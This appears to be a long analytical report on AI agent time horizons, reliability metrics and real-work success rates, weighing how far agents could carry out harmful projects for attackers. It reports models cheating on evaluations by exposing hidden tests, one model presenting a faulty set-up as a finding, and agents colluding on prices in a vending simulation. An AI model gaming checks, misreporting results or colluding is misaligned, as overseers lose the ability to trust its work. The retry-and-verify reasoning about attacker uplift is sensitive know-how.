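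Twenty-seven hours is between three and four working days. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, overstates this as about a full working week. The word "finish" is also misleading, because half the attempts fail.

A rough check gives slightly slower growth. An increase from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the difference is unsurprising. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is harder to reconcile with the 27-hour figure. If that estimate had been exact and the horizon had then doubled every 3.6 months, the best models would have reached nearly 70 hours nine months later. The same growth from the bottom of the confidence interval gives 30 hours, close to what METR found, so the 12-hour estimate may have been too high.

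The same noise made forecasting difficult. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. In March, after joining METR, she called her software forecasts much too conservative. The 27 hours METR reported in November is close to her original median, although the tasks were again different.

### How firm the numbers are

When METR fits its curves, it treats the human time for each task as exact. That is a strong assumption when only one or two people finished a task, and stronger still when nobody did. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's main chart to see how much this assumption matters. The reanalysis allowed for failed human attempts, the small number of attempts and times that were only estimates.

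The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%, and a systematic error only as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Counting failed human attempts raised the estimated time horizons by 28–47%, or more than a third on average. If someone gives up on a task after ten hours, the task probably takes longer than that, so it is reasonable to count the attempt. METR leaves such attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, which is also a reasonable approach.

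An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that is proportionally larger for longer tasks distorts it. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the real growth would be faster than METR's chart shows. Estimated times for long tasks could also be wrong in either direction, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in METR's newest set are estimates.

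The uncertainty in the horizons matters less for the argument about growth than for estimates of what an attacker can do today. If METR's figures are too high by a factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings, then at the current pace agents will reach any given horizon a little over four months later than expected. The same error is serious for estimates of what an attacker can do today, because a 12-hour agent and a 62-hour agent would be useful for quite different projects.

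The method of analysis also matters more as agents reach the limits of the tests. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed those for older models less.

Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. It detected these attempts more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

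This behaviour could hamper an attacker too. An attacker who retries each stage until it works needs a dependable way to check for success, and the check becomes less dependable if the agent learns to pass it without doing the work. Some checks are much harder to fake than others. An office manager can see for herself whether the new laptops connect to the file server, but she may not discover that a report of working backups is false until she needs one months later.

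Even a well-measured past trend does not determine what comes next. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth models to the January 2026 data. The models fit about equally well but make very different predictions. The same analysis estimates that METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten, which is another reason not to rely on the figure of five and a half hours.

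If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 167 hours, a month of human work, around September 2027. At the older rate of seven months, it would get there around June 2028. Even the later date is well before 2030, which METR's researchers got by extending their original trend. These dates depend on the assumption of steady growth. In a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, changing a single number for how quickly growth speeds up moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

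### Tasks that need judgement

METR's horizons cover tasks whose answers a program can check. The November update also included work that needs judgement, and METR reported those results separately, without converting them into hours.

In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR's ratings had improved, though, from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

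Earlier evaluations had found similar weaknesses. In June 2026 METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. By November METR considered a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, a substantial step forward on checkable tasks, but still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

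One likely reason for the gap is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the training rewards those that pass a check. This works well for programming and mathematics, where the check is automatic and quick. It works less well for choosing a research direction, where a good choice may take months to show results and people may never agree that it was good. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that on the three measures where progress had recently accelerated, the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

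Nobody knows how fast the gap is closing, because METR has few judgement tasks and people have to score them. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. METR found no model that could replace an experienced researcher in deciding what was worth doing, which supports the sceptics on that point.

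Whether that would stop a harmful project depends on where the project needs judgement. Many steps in breaking into a computer network give immediate feedback, because a password works or it doesn't. Those steps are more like METR's checkable tasks, and agents' hacking ability has also grown quickly. Choosing a realistic plan and noticing that it has gone wrong are closer to the judgement tasks. A capable attacker can make those decisions and leave the rest to the agent, but a novice may have to rely on the agent's judgement, even about whether the plan is any good.

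### What a 27-hour horizon leaves out

A 50% horizon is a poor guide to what someone can safely delegate. According to the January note for METR, some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to detect.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon because its tests cannot measure one. Measuring it would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are difficult to design and time. The January note estimates that each range of task lengths would need about 300 highly varied tasks. An agent with a 99% success rate would fail only about three of them, so a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. If design errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

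METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. The missing figure for higher reliability still matters for any project with a step that allows only one attempt. METR's tests show that agents are getting better at long tasks, but they are much weaker evidence of how often an agent gets a short, critical step right.

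The tests also measure a narrow range of work. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and all are self-contained, with clear instructions. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, though they were growing at similar rates. That ratio may well have changed since, but if it still held, a 27-hour software horizon would correspond to between 16 and 40 minutes of screen-based work. Physical work was further behind. The January note put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

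The time a task takes a person is not always a good measure of how hard it is for an AI, even within software. OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs and found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model would succeed. So an agent with a long average horizon might fail at a short project or complete a surprisingly long one, depending on the work involved.

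Real projects are also messier than METR's tasks. METR found in 2025 that agents did worse when tasks were less tidy, and that they scored much lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from companies' internal data that horizons in real work are far shorter. METR's human times also overstate how long a task takes someone who knows the system well, because the people it hires start each task without background knowledge. A task that takes them 27 hours might take the system's regular administrator much less time, so an agent's horizon would be shorter if measured in the administrator's hours. An outsider attacking an unfamiliar network, though, would be in roughly the same position as the people METR hires.

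Even METR can no longer find the upper limit of the best models with its own tests. It could not find the limit for Mythos 5 in June. In September, it ran only a few tests of its own on Mythos 5.1 and based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

Projects that take months are outside the range of these tests. Adding longer tasks of the same kind would not fully solve this, because most human work on that scale involves other people, while METR's tasks are for an agent working alone. It is also unclear what a three-year horizon would mean, a question raised in the January note. It could mean that an agent does as well as a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it needs no manager. METR has no tasks that involve a continuing exchange with a person, so its results cannot distinguish between the two.

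For the same reason, these tests do not measure how much an attacker gains by supervising an agent and stepping in when it goes wrong. An attacker should have to step in less often if the agent has a longer horizon, but according to the January note, the remaining failures will probably be more complex and take more human work to fix.

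## Tests of consistency, recovery and coherence in long runs

METR's horizons show how often agents fail on tasks of a given length, but give little information about how they fail. Suppose the office manager's agent is setting up the network. If it succeeds on Monday but fails on Tuesday with the same instructions, its performance varies between runs. If it leaves one department out of the backups and reports that everything works, it has made an undetected error. If it spends the afternoon redesigning the guests' login page while half the staff have no accounts, it has lost track of its goal.

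Variation between runs matters less to an attacker who can recognise one good run and discard the rest. But an agent that makes undetected errors or loses track of its goal is as bad for an attacker as for a legitimate user.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, made one of the broadest attempts to measure how agents fail. The researchers, at Princeton University, took from aviation, nuclear power and car safety the principle that reliability differs from average performance. They released a draft in February and later a corrected version with newer models. Their twelve metrics fall under four dimensions, which matter to an attacker in different degrees:

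| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Importance to an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order and cost the same | Small, if a good run is easy to recognise |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives broken tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Moderate, because real computer systems are full of faults and odd formats |
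| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score combining the two | Large, if the agent's own report is the only success check |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks the rules of a legitimate task, and how serious the consequences are | Small, unless the mistake exposes the attacker or destroys something the project needs |

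The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. They also handled simulated airline customers in τ-bench, where the researchers kept 26 of the 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the data formats and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

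In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' average accuracy across the two tests ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%. Their overall reliability, which is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tracker leaves safety out of this score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Rabanser and colleagues concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but they were only slightly more reliable on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

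The gap between gains in accuracy and gains in reliability depends partly on how one measures improvement. On τ-bench, Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page gives one version of that model an accuracy of 60.3% and a reliability of 0.81. For GPT-5.5, Princeton's *Agent* page gives 79.5% and 0.89. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points and reliability by 0.08, but reliability had less room to rise. GPT-5.5 removed 48% of the older model's failures and 42% of its shortfall from perfect reliability, which are similar rates of progress. The lack of progress on GAIA is better evidence for the sceptics, because GAIA's open-ended tasks allow many routes to an answer, as a real project would, whereas τ-bench permits only a narrow set of actions.

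### How the consistency score works

The metric that bears most directly on repeated attempts is outcome consistency, which measures whether an agent gets the same result each time. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)².

With five successes in five runs, p is 1 and the score is 1. Four successes give (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. The score rises again to 0.36 for one success and 1 for none, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The agent's overall score is the average across all tasks.

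*New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the February draft, gave a range of 30–75% for this metric. The draft's formula mistakenly scored a task as zero unless all five runs had the same outcome, so those percentages are the share of tasks with five identical outcomes. With the corrected formula, the 15 agents' averages across the two tests range from 0.55 to 0.87.

On GAIA, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 62.8% and an outcome consistency of 0.60, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page. Any task with mixed results scores 0.36 or 0.04 for consistency, so an average of 0.60 means that results were mixed on roughly 40–60% of the tasks. If both figures come from the same five runs, GPT-5.5 solved at least 75% of the tasks at least once, but no more than 48% of them every time. Someone able to recognise a right answer could therefore get one for at least three quarters of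 the tasks by running the agent five times, even though a company that needs the right answer every time could depend on it for fewer than half.

A model can also score high on consistency by repeatedly failing, which makes it less useful to an attacker. Claude 3 Haiku, an old and weak model, scored 0.76 for consistency on τ-bench with an accuracy of only 20.5%, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page. It nearly matched GPT-5.2's consistency score of 0.80, but mostly because it kept failing the same tasks, so more attempts would have helped it very little.

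Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. An airline would consider this variation a defect, but it helps an attacker whose first attempt has failed, because the next one is less likely to repeat the same mistake. Some models' results also changed considerably when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, so an attacker could easily vary repeated attempts by rewording the instructions.

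### Errors that nobody notices

An agent's confidence is a poor guide to which of its attempts succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues paired each of an agent's successes with each of its failures and counted how often the agent had been more confident about the success. Guessing would give 50%. The agents ranged from 57% to 80% on GAIA, with GPT-5.5 at 76%. An attacker who had one good and one bad result from GPT-5.5 and kept the one with the higher confidence would therefore keep the bad one about a quarter of the time. The pairs came from different tasks, some much easier than others, so confidence may be even less reliable for choosing between two attempts at the same task.

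When the researchers made the agents' tools fail, most agents coped well by trying again or finding another way. But a broken tool usually produces an error message, while an agent's own mistake may produce no signal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 1,794 runs by coding agents in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. By then the agent may have done a lot of work that depends on the mistake.

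The twelve metrics do not directly measure how well an agent repairs its own mistakes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, adds recoverability for agents that change their surroundings or retain memory. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports on 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. When they recovered from only some errors, they completed 18.0%, so a single unrepaired error seems to cause most of the drop in completion. Easier tasks may also have errors that are easier to repair, so recovery itself probably does not account for the whole difference.

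Small models are bad at recovering from their own errors. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B repaired only about 19% of its faulty steps in tests of extended tool use. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of twenty steps right, repairing 19% of its errors raises its chance of finishing the task from 36% to only 44%. Qwen3-8B is far weaker than the leading models, so this result is better evidence about agents that can run on a single private computer than about the most capable agents.

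Comparing leading models is harder because they make different mistakes at different points. *SecondChance* (2026) deals with this by restoring the situation just after an agent's error and letting other agents continue from there. It uses errors that agents really made, whereas most earlier tests planted artificial ones. It found that models differ in how they recover, which suggests that an attacker whose agent is stuck might do better by handing the work to another model.

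Software can also make up for some of a model's weakness at recovering from errors. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saved matching copies of an agent's working record and its environment, so that the agent could return to an earlier point and try again with information from the failed attempt. This keeps faulty settings from carrying over to the next attempt, but it works only where someone can save and restore the environment. An attacker can do that on a private machine but not on somebody else's network. The method also requires a person or a program to notice that the run has gone wrong.

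### Carrying out a plan that someone else has made

An attacker may already have a good plan, perhaps from an expert or a model, and want an agent only to carry it out. Sinha and colleagues' running-total task tests only the ability to carry out a plan, because it supplies both the plan and the knowledge.

The test scored each turn on whether the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Mistakes carried over from earlier turns did not count again, so the fall in accuracy over many turns came from new mistakes.

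Small models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 when every earlier answer had been corrected, so the length of the record was part of the problem. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect with a correct record but less accurate when it contained planted errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. One likely cause is that training teaches a language model to continue a text in the most probable way, and a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more probable.

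The Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering avoided self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Training that rewards correct results instead of likely continuations may also have helped. In models that did not reason, removing the earlier turns from the record reduced self-conditioning, but telling them to check their own work did not fully eliminate it.

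Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,800 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 1,900. A short test would hardly distinguish the two. Adding numbers is much simpler than real work, where a model can choose among many actions, but these results make it hard to argue that language models are in principle unable to carry out long tasks.

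*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) later separated two ways in which an early error can spoil a long run. Qwen3-8B kept a ledger for 400 steps without reasoning first. At each step it had to number the record, add two figures and spot records it had already seen. The numbering was perfect over 8,000 steps. When Serval then added 10 to one of the model's record numbers, the model carried on counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Every later number was therefore wrong, although the model made no further counting errors.

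A short reminder of the true number, repeated before each message, corrected the count within two steps in all 20 runs. But when Serval inserted irrelevant material before every step, the numbering failed in every run, and repeating the ledger's rules before each step led the model to misidentify duplicates within 25 steps. The useful reminder came from a program that had the correct count. In a real project, someone would have to keep an accurate record of what the agent had done. That is easy when counting files but much harder when judging whether a plan is still working.

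More recent models also struggle on some long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asked models to write programs that build working three-dimensional scenes, in which each stage has to follow physically from the one before. Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code software and GPT-6 Astra scored roughly a fifth as high on 13-step tasks as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran in OpenAI's Codex software. Scenes with more stages may be harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole decline. The difference between the two GPT-6 Astra results suggests that a test with plain scaffolding can understate what a well-equipped attacker could do.

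### A simulated year in business

The best-known test of long-horizon coherence is Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, introduced in February 2025. An agent runs a vending machine and has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each task is simple, but a run is so long that the agent must keep track of what it has ordered, what has arrived and what it is trying to achieve.

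Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some. Agents forgot orders or misread delivery dates, then treated the missing stock as a crisis and rarely returned to selling drinks. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the business as closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. These failures did not clearly coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

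The second version is harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, it covers a full simulated year, adds complications such as dishonest suppliers, and averages each model's score over five runs. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. It found that models were getting better at staying coherent but still lacked some of the analytical skill a top score requires. A low balance is therefore no longer good evidence that an agent lost the goal, because the agent may have pursued it steadily with mediocre prices.

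*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) reported on a version in which three models ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but this can't be compared with results from the solo version because the models were taking customers from one another. Their behaviour is more informative than their balances. They emailed one another to coordinate prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Agents that can do this are much more capable than the 2025 models that could not cope with a late delivery.

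An average over five runs can hide one that collapsed. A business owner who gets that run loses money, and an attacker who has only one chance fails. An attacker running five copies can stop the one that collapses, because a supervisor can often easily see that an agent has lost track of its goal, for example when it starts writing to the FBI. A gradual shift toward a slightly different aim would be harder to catch.

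### The sceptics' best case

Together, these tests support a stronger sceptical argument than error compounding alone. An agent's first mistake often happens early in a run but isn't noticeable until late, and the agent's confidence is a poor guide to whether it has succeeded. An attacker who delegates a long project to an agent may therefore receive five results that all look finished and be unable to tell which of them works. Someone who follows an AI's advice but does the work themselves at least sees what happens at each stage.

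Rabanser and colleagues also argue that agents doing high-stakes autonomous work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before their unpredictable errors stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to get there. They expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. If so, going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much effort as going from 90% to 99%, and the last few errors could persist for years.

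The strongest reply is that an attacker can often get that accuracy without a better agent. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time, its failures are independent, and a dependable check follows each attempt. At least one of three attempts will then succeed 99.9% of the time. An attacker working on a private copy of a system can discard the failures, whereas an airline can't do this with refunds because a wrong refund reaches the customer before anyone checks it. Saved checkpoints and an outside record of progress make repeated attempts faster, and neither requires a better model. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on each benchmark with only one set of scaffolding, and they acknowledge that other scaffolding could produce quite different results.

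This reply works best for computer tasks that give quick feedback, where it seems stronger than the sceptics' case. It is much weaker for projects whose success can be seen only at the end, or that the attacker cannot rehearse. A novice is also in a worse position than an expert, because the quality of the checks and the record of progress depends on the skill of the person who designs them.

But advice also works badly in those conditions. A novice who cannot recognise a failed stage in an agent's work may not recognise one in their own, and doing the work by hand takes longer and allows fewer attempts. The sceptics need to show that people following advice catch more errors than people supervising an agent, but none of these experiments includes either group. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan call collaboration between agents and humans "woefully under-theorized and under-measured", and in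 February they knew of no work that had measured it on tasks with many steps.

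## Agents' success rates in ordinary work

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. In ordinary jobs, instructions may be vague, colleagues may know important facts that nobody has written down, and someone has to be willing to use the result. People can also step in when an agent goes wrong, so records of ordinary work give some idea of how much agents depend on human help.

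### OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often these agents finish a task without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

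Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half*, counts the other 75% as failures, but some of those tasks may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in.

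OpenAI's September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), describes how the company had judged success until then. An AI agent classified the outcome of each task, and OpenAI measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would need. The company excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It updated the method for the November comparison, so some of these rules may not apply to the 46% figure.

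Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents' success rate look too high. Tasks with a quick check, such as whether a program runs or crashes, are more likely to have a clear outcome, and agents tend to do better at them. The results also exclude work that researchers kept for themselves, perhaps often because they expected an agent to fail.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they handed over more of the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved, but if they delegated harder tasks, it would understate the agents' improvement. OpenAI's customers have been changing what they delegate. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual Codex users who had delegated a task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the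 first half of the year. Sorting tasks by length removes some of the effect of such changes on the success rate, but tasks of the same length can still differ greatly in difficulty.

Success fell fairly slowly as tasks got longer. If the hazard rate were constant, a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply about 21% on the longer ones, but the actual rate was 35%. That fits the declining hazard rate that Hamilton found in METR's data, though researchers may also choose more carefully which long tasks to give agents.

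According to OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. Some of those tasks might have succeeded without help, because a researcher may step in only to save time or to change the request.

### Epoch AI's staff tasks

Epoch AI tested six models on its own employees' work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined scale of many benchmarks.

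*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October test of earlier models on five categories of Epoch's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch marked the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%.

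Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these results if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while a human designer produced a simple one.

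GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have had little reason to suspect a fault in the set-up.

An agent that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the work, since the missing items may be the hardest and someone still has to find and fix each mistake. But agents can do some simpler tasks acceptably. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho had tried to automate his own job, but AI failed every task he gave it. He expected that to change by the end of the decade.

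### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. He calculates the ratio of the 80% horizon estimated from benchmarks to the 80% horizon in real work. The benchmark estimate converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the horizon that METR's tests would be expected to give. The real-work estimate comes from OpenAI's internal data, or from similar data that Google published in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

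One of Naam's charts puts the benchmark estimate for the most capable models at 26.7 hours on 1 September. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The horizons in real work are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The ratios are much smaller when he uses the benchmark score of the same model that the company's data describe:

| Source of the longer estimate | Ratio to OpenAI's horizon | Ratio to Google's horizon |
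| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark scores of the most capable models | 133 | 177 |
| Benchmark scores of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress | 111 | 114 |

The ratios for matching models are fairer. Horizons of 12 and 9 minutes in real work would imply benchmark estimates of a little over six hours, close to the five and a half hours that METR's November results suggest. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September looks far too long, because METR's longest 50% horizon for a public model in November was only about 27 hours.

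OpenAI's October success rates allow a rough check on the 12 minutes. If the typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's log-logistic curve passes through both rates when the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March shows how differently the horizons have grown:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
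| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 20% | 3.4 hours | 18 hours |

These figures are rough because each month has only two data points, and the longest and shortest horizons are the least certain. If agents had finished 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would hardly have changed. Still, the table is consistent with Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than forecast. The 50% horizon, which matters more to an attacker who can tolerate several failures, seems to have doubled about every five months.

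Naam considers three objections to his comparison, one of which is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure. Converting a general index to METR's horizons could easily produce errors for new models, and the 26.7-hour estimate suggests that it did. But METR's own results give ratios of about 27 for OpenAI and 36 for Google, so a large gap remains even without the index.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. The nearest figure is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure cannot be compared with OpenAI's success rates. Epoch's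 test is more helpful because it scored both companies' models, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same average. A thirtyfold lead for Anthropic's public models would be hard to reconcile with that tie, although the company may have much stronger models that it has not released.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could deliver, such as a repair for a fault in someone else's system. Suppose, as an illustration, that 20% of the tasks in both groups were impossible. Agents would then have finished about 58% of the possible shorter tasks and 44% of the possible longer ones. The 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 44, and a similar correction would cut Naam's ratio from 33 to about 12.

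People's success rates are another reason for caution in interpreting a short 80% horizon. In METR's earlier tests, people's 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, but on the curve Hamilton fitted to those results, their 80% horizon would be about four minutes. Professionals are still useful for longer work, so a short 80% horizon doesn't rule out a good deal of success on much longer tasks.

OpenAI and METR also count success differently. OpenAI's rate excludes any task in which a person stepped in, while nobody steps in during METR's tests. OpenAI's time estimates may also assume a researcher who already knows the system, unlike the people METR times.

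Naam is therefore right that we can't assume a 27-hour horizon holds in ordinary work. The exact ratios are much less certain. At a 50% success rate, the gap between METR's November figure and the rough calculation from OpenAI's data is about twelvefold, but impossible tasks and different ways of counting could explain part of it. If the whole gap were real and stayed the same size, agents' progress in ordinary work would lag by about three and a half doublings, or 13 months at the pace METR currently measures.

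### From ordinary work to harmful projects

Two of the mistakes in Epoch's October test would affect an attacker very differently. A crowded chart falls below the standard expected of an employee but still contains the information. When an agent mistakes the effect of a faulty experimental set-up for a discovery, the result is worse than no result, because someone may base the next month's work on it. An attacker would therefore learn little from an average score of 65% without knowing which requirements the agent had missed.

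Some harmful projects need only a crude result. A program for breaking into a company's network or disabling it may have to work only once, while code that serves millions of users has to be fast, safe to change and compatible with the systems around it. OpenAI's 25% success rate for serving code may therefore understate how often agents would succeed at such projects.

Other harmful projects have standards at least as strict as an employer's. An intruder who wants to stay hidden for months needs an agent that makes few conspicuous mistakes. A weapon that depends on a delicate physical process may not work at all if one part is slightly wrong. For these projects, the low success rates in ordinary work are a better guide to how often agents would succeed, and may even be too high.

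Hidden context can also make an attacker's task harder. An agent at OpenAI works inside systems that its users know well and can explain, but an agent attacking a stranger's network has to work out for itself how that network is set up. Attackers can reduce this difficulty by choosing targets that use common software, but they have less choice when they want to harm a particular organisation.

Researchers can also delegate the easy tasks to agents and do the rest themselves, but an attacker needs someone to complete every stage. If a project needed one task at each of OpenAI's two success rates, 79% and 25%, an agent would complete both about 20% of the time. With up to three independent tries at each task and a reliable way to check the results, the chance would rise to 57%. If a person could reliably do the harder task instead, the chance would be 79% without any retries.

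OpenAI's researchers are experts in the work they supervise, and a skilled attacker could intervene as they do. The success rates without intervention better indicate what a novice could achieve, although a novice would probably also write worse instructions and accept more bad results.

Expert users value agents despite their failures. According to The Rundown AI, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. Over two thirds of researchers had four or more agents working at once at the busiest point of an average day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Researchers interviewed for the same study criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop", so they did not think the work was reliable.

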